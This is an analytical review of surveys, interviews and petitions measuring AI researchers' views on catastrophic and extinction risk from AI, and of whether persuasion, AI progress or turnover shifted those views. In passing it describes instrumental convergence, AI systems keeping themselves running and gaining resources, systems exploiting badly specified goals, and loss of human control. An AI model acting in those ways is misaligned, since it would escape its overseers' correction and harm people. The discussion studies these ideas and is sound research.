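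Respondents rated nine statements, including "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Agreement with this statement is 78% in the abstract and 77% in the results table. The table also shows that 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

These percentages add up to more than 100, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are generally overstated (77 + 43 − 100 = 20). Someone can reasonably believe that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want engineers to keep it in mind. The 78% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers think a catastrophe is likely.

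Field also tested how well people knew the ideas behind the debate. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction, part of Russell's argument, that advanced AI systems will tend to keep themselves running and gain resources, whatever their final goals.

According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but this doesn't match the results. There, 63% had never heard of it or knew it only by name. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% must have heard of it. Respondents were more familiar with the alignment problem, which 33% had never heard of or knew only by name. That share was 43% for empirical risk minimisation, a standard machine learning principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data.

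The people least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field describes two clusters of opinion, that AI is a tool people can control and that it is an agent they might not be able to control. People with the first view tended to know less about safety research, want AGI sooner and think they could simply turn off an AI that behaved badly.

Some of this pattern comes from how Field recruited people. Safety fellows know the vocabulary because they work on the problem, and they usually chose that work because they were worried. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average response to the statement that risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

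These averages also come from very few people. The percentages Field gives for respondents' careers fit a total of 86 people, not 111, with 57 academics and 14 people from industry. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems only seven of them rated the statements. The sample is too small to compare groups precisely, and the correlation does not show whether learning about safety makes people more concerned.

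### Interviews about AI that does AI research

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about a more specific danger, the automation of AI research. AI systems that could do this research could help build better successors, which could do the same again, faster each time, in a process called an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

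They had invited 182 people. Of the 25 they interviewed, they found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional contacts or earlier interviewees' recommendations. They looked for critics of the idea as well as supporters, and asked interviewees to suggest people who disagreed with them. But nearly everyone they approached had some link to the subject, so the result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to 80% of AI researchers.

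The interviews are more useful for seeing where informed people disagree. Most interviewees expected AI to progress from a coding assistant to a system that could carry out whole research projects, but they differed on how soon this would happen and what governments should do about it. Almost all favoured measures to make companies' work more transparent. They were split on regulatory "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them.

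Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Seven interviewees worked at those companies, four had left them and nine were academics, so a few different interviewees could have changed this result. If the difference is real, company researchers may see evidence in their work that outsiders cannot, or people who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to take those jobs.

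The split does not extend to everyone who works for a business. In the UCL survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and in Field's earlier survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Most firms that use AI are not trying to build its most advanced forms, so a poll that reports "industry" opinion can miss the views of people at the few companies that are.

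In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a blog post about the interviews, Field (2026) writes that researchers at the top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. The interviews support this for people who had thought about the subject and agreed to talk, but they don't show how common the worry is among those companies' staff.

### Samples chosen for their concern

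Who is surveyed can change the answer far more than anything that happened between ESPAI waves. Before the Harvard event, the audience answered a question adapted from ESPAI's general extinction question, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times ESPAI's 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend. Two more years of AI progress may also have contributed, and so may changes to the question, which offered probability ranges and added the word "unimpeded".

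A similar contrast appeared in February 2026, when 59 leaders in AI safety answered a survey before an invitation-only meeting on existential risk. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and their mean was 34%, compared with 5% and 14% for ESPAI's 100-year version of the question. The lowest answer among the safety leaders was 5%, the same as the median among the conference authors.

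People usually become leaders in AI safety because they already think the risk is high, so their median estimate cannot represent the opinion of the field. Even in this group, not everyone who gave a high estimate wanted more work on AI escaping control. On average they leaned very slightly towards giving that problem a smaller share of resources, while 43 of the 59 wanted to put more into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

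*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a public statement rather than a poll, and 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

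Someone who opposes slowing AI development today could still sign the statement, because it calls for the means to do so but not for their use yet.

The statement is a petition, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of people support it. The 1,171 signatures would mean 12% support if 10,000 people had seen it and felt free to sign, but 59% if only 2,000 had. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never heard of it or preferred not to take a public position. The signatories also include executives and other staff, so they are not a sample of researchers. A later version of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,386 names, but that 18% increase could have happened without anyone changing their mind. The count does show that well over a thousand people inside these companies were willing to put their names to the request.

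Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Digital Journal, 7 November).

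## Did outreach or events change researchers' minds?

Four things could explain why machine learning researchers gave more support to safety research in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. People worried about AI may have persuaded them. Researchers may have reacted to events and to progress in AI. Many newcomers may have joined the field already holding different views. Or the surveys may have reached a different mix of people, or respondents may have understood the questions differently.

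If persuasion was the cause, opinion should shift after the arguments reach researchers, and most among those who had heard little of them before. If events were the cause, opinion should shift after major events, even among researchers no campaigner had spoken to. If turnover was the cause, individuals' views should stay the same, but newcomers' views should differ from veterans'. If people began to read a question differently, answers to it should change, but answers to differently worded questions on the same subject should not.

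These causes can also work together. A student who is persuaded by a book about AI risk and then publishes a first paper enters the surveys as a newcomer. Advocates also find it easier to make their case after an impressive new system comes out.

### The order of events

| Period | Support for more safety research at the end | Outreach and events |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2016 survey | 47–49% | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014); an open letter on AI safety research (2015) |
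| 2016 to 2019 surveys | 68%, with different wording | Early technical safety agendas; protests at Google over military AI (2018); GPT-2 (2019) |
| 2019 to 2022 surveys | 68% | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 2022 to 2023 surveys | 70% | ChatGPT (November 2022); the letter calling for a pause in AI development (March 2023); the statement on extinction risk (May 2023) |

The rise was complete by the summer of 2022, so ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, which all came later, cannot have caused it. GPT-3 is harder to rule out, because the 2019 figure suggests the rise came before GPT-3 too, but the question was worded differently that year, and some of the real increase may have come between 2019 and 2022.

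The safety-priority question could still miss effects of later events, since its answers are relative to the priority safety has now. The share of respondents who thought Russell's alignment problem was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI fell from 63% in 2016 to 40% in 2022, according to AI Impacts, and to 30% in 2023. If about 260 people answered in 2022, as for the safety-priority question, chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 2022 to 2023. But the share calling the problem very important, or among the most important, also slipped between those years, from 58% to 54%. ChatGPT may have made the work seem more timely to some researchers without making the problem seem more important.

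Researchers responded to ChatGPT by updating their forecasts of what AI will do and when, but their support for safety research hardly changed. Their expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Field cites survey evidence that ChatGPT's release significantly affected how participants saw progress towards human-level AI.

Researchers' estimates of catastrophe don't show a lasting rise. The mean probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% in 2016, according to AI Impacts, and 7% in 2019, according to Zhang and colleagues. It rose to 14% in 2022 and fell back to 9% in 2023. If advocates changed researchers' minds, they probably persuaded them that safety is worth working on rather than that catastrophe is likely.

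### Early outreach and its rivals

The timing is only loosely consistent with early outreach having raised concern. Bostrom's book and the 2015 letter came out before the first survey, so anyone they persuaded immediately is already counted in that survey's 47–49%. They can explain the later rise only if their influence spread slowly, for instance by drawing in researchers and funders who then influenced others.

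Technical safety papers fit the dates better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, appeared in June 2016 as the first survey was closing. It presented safety as a set of engineering problems that machine learning researchers could work on. That approach matches a later finding by Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022. According to Field's summary, they prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical writing.

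But other changes between 2016 and 2019 could also have led researchers to favour safety work, even if they had never read Bostrom. AI improved, and Zhang and colleagues found that researchers' forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier in those three years. The date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of new language models. AI also became politically controversial. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military project, and companies, governments and campaign groups published dozens of sets of AI ethics principles.

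The meaning of "safety" may also have changed. As more researchers worked on fairness and robustness (making systems cope with unusual or hostile inputs), some may have come to regard this work as safety research. When they supported "more safety research", they could then have meant more research in their own field. The 2019 definition encouraged this reading by giving robustness as an example.

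A change in what people take "AI safety" to mean can't explain all of the shift in opinion, because views also changed on Russell's problem, and that question doesn't depend on the term. That change could also have a cause other than persuasion. Researchers who had watched their own systems exploit badly specified goals may have found Russell's argument more convincing for that reason.

### New researchers or changed minds?

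The conferences grew so fast that turnover alone could have produced the rise. AI Impacts invited 1,634 authors in 2016. In 2022 it invited about 4,271, a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, so the whole group was roughly 8,500. Even if everyone from 2016 was still publishing there, they made up only 19% of it. Suppose none of them had changed their mind and 49% still wanted more safety research. Overall support then reaches 68% if support among newcomers is *x*, where

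0.19 × 49% + 0.81 × *x* = 68%, so *x* ≈ 72%.

Newcomers would have to be about 23 points more supportive than veterans, and the evidence that they are is mixed. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concluded from another person's analysis of the 2022 ESPAI data that early-career researchers seemed more concerned on three questions, including the one on safety research, though the strength of the effect varied. In Gates's own interviews, those who rejected the arguments about AI risk were, if anything, slightly younger than those who accepted them. In the 2023 ESPAI data, highly cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else.

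A 23-point gap should be easy to see, and none of these comparisons suggests one that large. Turnover probably explains part of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it. Even in a young field, a stable gap between younger and older researchers can change the average only if the field gets younger or its newcomers differ more from their predecessors.

### The same people at different times

Panels avoid the problem of turnover because they survey the same people again. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents, whose expected date for HLMI had moved 14 years later. That change was not statistically significant, and most of it came from one form of the question. Among the 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the average probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%. The other 27, who gave a number of years instead, showed no clear change, so neither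 group's forecasts suggest that AI progress was persuading them.

Their view of whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity also barely changed on average. On a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), 68 people averaged 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019. The margin of error on the change is about ±0.18, so their fear could have increased modestly. For example, someone who moves 5 percentage points of probability from "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad" lowers their score by only 0.10.

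These comparisons cover forecasts and overall impact but not support for safety research, the answer that changed most across the field. The matched panel from 2022 could provide that comparison, but AI Impacts' account of that year's survey includes no results from the panel.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is larger and more recent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has polled it regularly since summer 2025. At the start, its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists, so more than half were not technical AI experts. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

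*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares answers from April and May 2026 with answers from nine months earlier. Participants predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Fifteen percent moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level, so these larger changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

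Progress had given experts good reason to raise their forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey wave closed. That was only five of 15 problems, but experts had expected it to take another five years.

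LEAP's results are consistent with experts responding to AI progress, but panel members were also hearing arguments about AI during the same nine months, and there is no way to separate the two effects. Expecting AI to have a bigger impact also doesn't mean fearing it more. In the spring 2026 wave, 57.5% of experts predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that wave includes no estimate of extinction risk.

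### Direct tests of persuasion

Gates's interviews come closest to testing persuasion on the population that ESPAI surveys. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke to 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021.

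Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Even if the other 15 interviewees had all answered no, the shares would be 43% and 12%. Those are large effects for a single conversation. ChatGPT had not come out yet, so it can't have caused them.

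A "yes" doesn't show how far someone's beliefs moved, or even in which direction. Some researchers may have said yes to be polite, since the person asking had spent an hour talking with them. Gates chose names at random, but only researchers willing to have a long conversation about the future of AI took part. There was no control group of researchers who discussed something else, so we don't know how many would have reported a change anyway.

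Neither researchers' sympathy for the arguments nor their expectations about when AGI would arrive predicted whether the interviews had a lasting effect. None of those who did something new at work had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. People who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, as in Field's survey, but they may have sought out the subject because it already worried them.

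These interviews could not have produced the trend in the surveys. They reached about 1% of the roughly 8,500 authors in the 2022 group, so if half of the interviewees had switched to favouring more safety research, overall support would have risen by about half a percentage point. For persuasion to explain a 20-point rise, most of it must have come from books, papers, talks and colleagues, and nobody has measured their effect on individual researchers.

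The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, gave experts and superforecasters months to exchange reasons and revise their forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. We might expect a median well above ESPAI's 5% if long exposure to arguments about AI risk made experts much more worried.

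That is weak evidence, because the tournament's definition is narrower and excludes outcomes where people survive but lose control of their future. A single median also doesn't show how far each participant moved. The participants had volunteered for a demanding contest, and no comparison group made forecasts without the debate. AI Impacts also questioned who counted as an expert, since the organisers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the 2022 ESPAI, as an AI expert when he was not one.

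In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives results for 89 attendees, out of about 180, who answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged.

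The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, as the persuasion explanation predicts. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

This study is weak evidence about machine learning researchers. Only eight of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject, and everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is also one of the study's two authors. There was no control group, and people answered straight after the event, when they might have felt pressure to agree and had no time to reconsider. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If unimpressed people were more likely to skip the second one, the study overstates the effect.

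Still, if newcomers are the easiest people to persuade, early advocates had an advantage over today's. By late 2019, only 3% of respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey said they were not familiar with AI safety at all. Someone arguing for concern about AI risk today will mostly be talking to researchers who have already heard some version of the argument.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic warned of potential human extinction from AI, and several leading figures backed the warning. Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also warned that he now thinks there is a real chance that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and irreversible results (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

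No survey known to have been conducted since then shows whether other researchers agree. The spring LEAP wave closed in May. The survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported in November came out after the warnings, but people may have answered it before them, and it can't be compared directly with ESPAI.

Prominent researchers' views are a poor guide to the median researcher's. Christiano had been working on AI safety for at least ten years, so his statement shows that someone already concerned became more so. Journalists have a reason to report that a famous scientist fears extinction, while researchers who still think the risk is small have little reason to announce it. Suppose 50 well-known people in a field of 10,000 raise their estimates from 10% to 50%. The field's mean rises by 0.2 percentage points, and if its median was 5%, the median doesn't change.

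The warnings are an attempt to persuade, and they could influence other researchers later. But they are also a reaction to what AI systems can now do, so if the next survey finds more concern, the timing of the increase alone won't show whether the warnings or the systems' abilities caused it.
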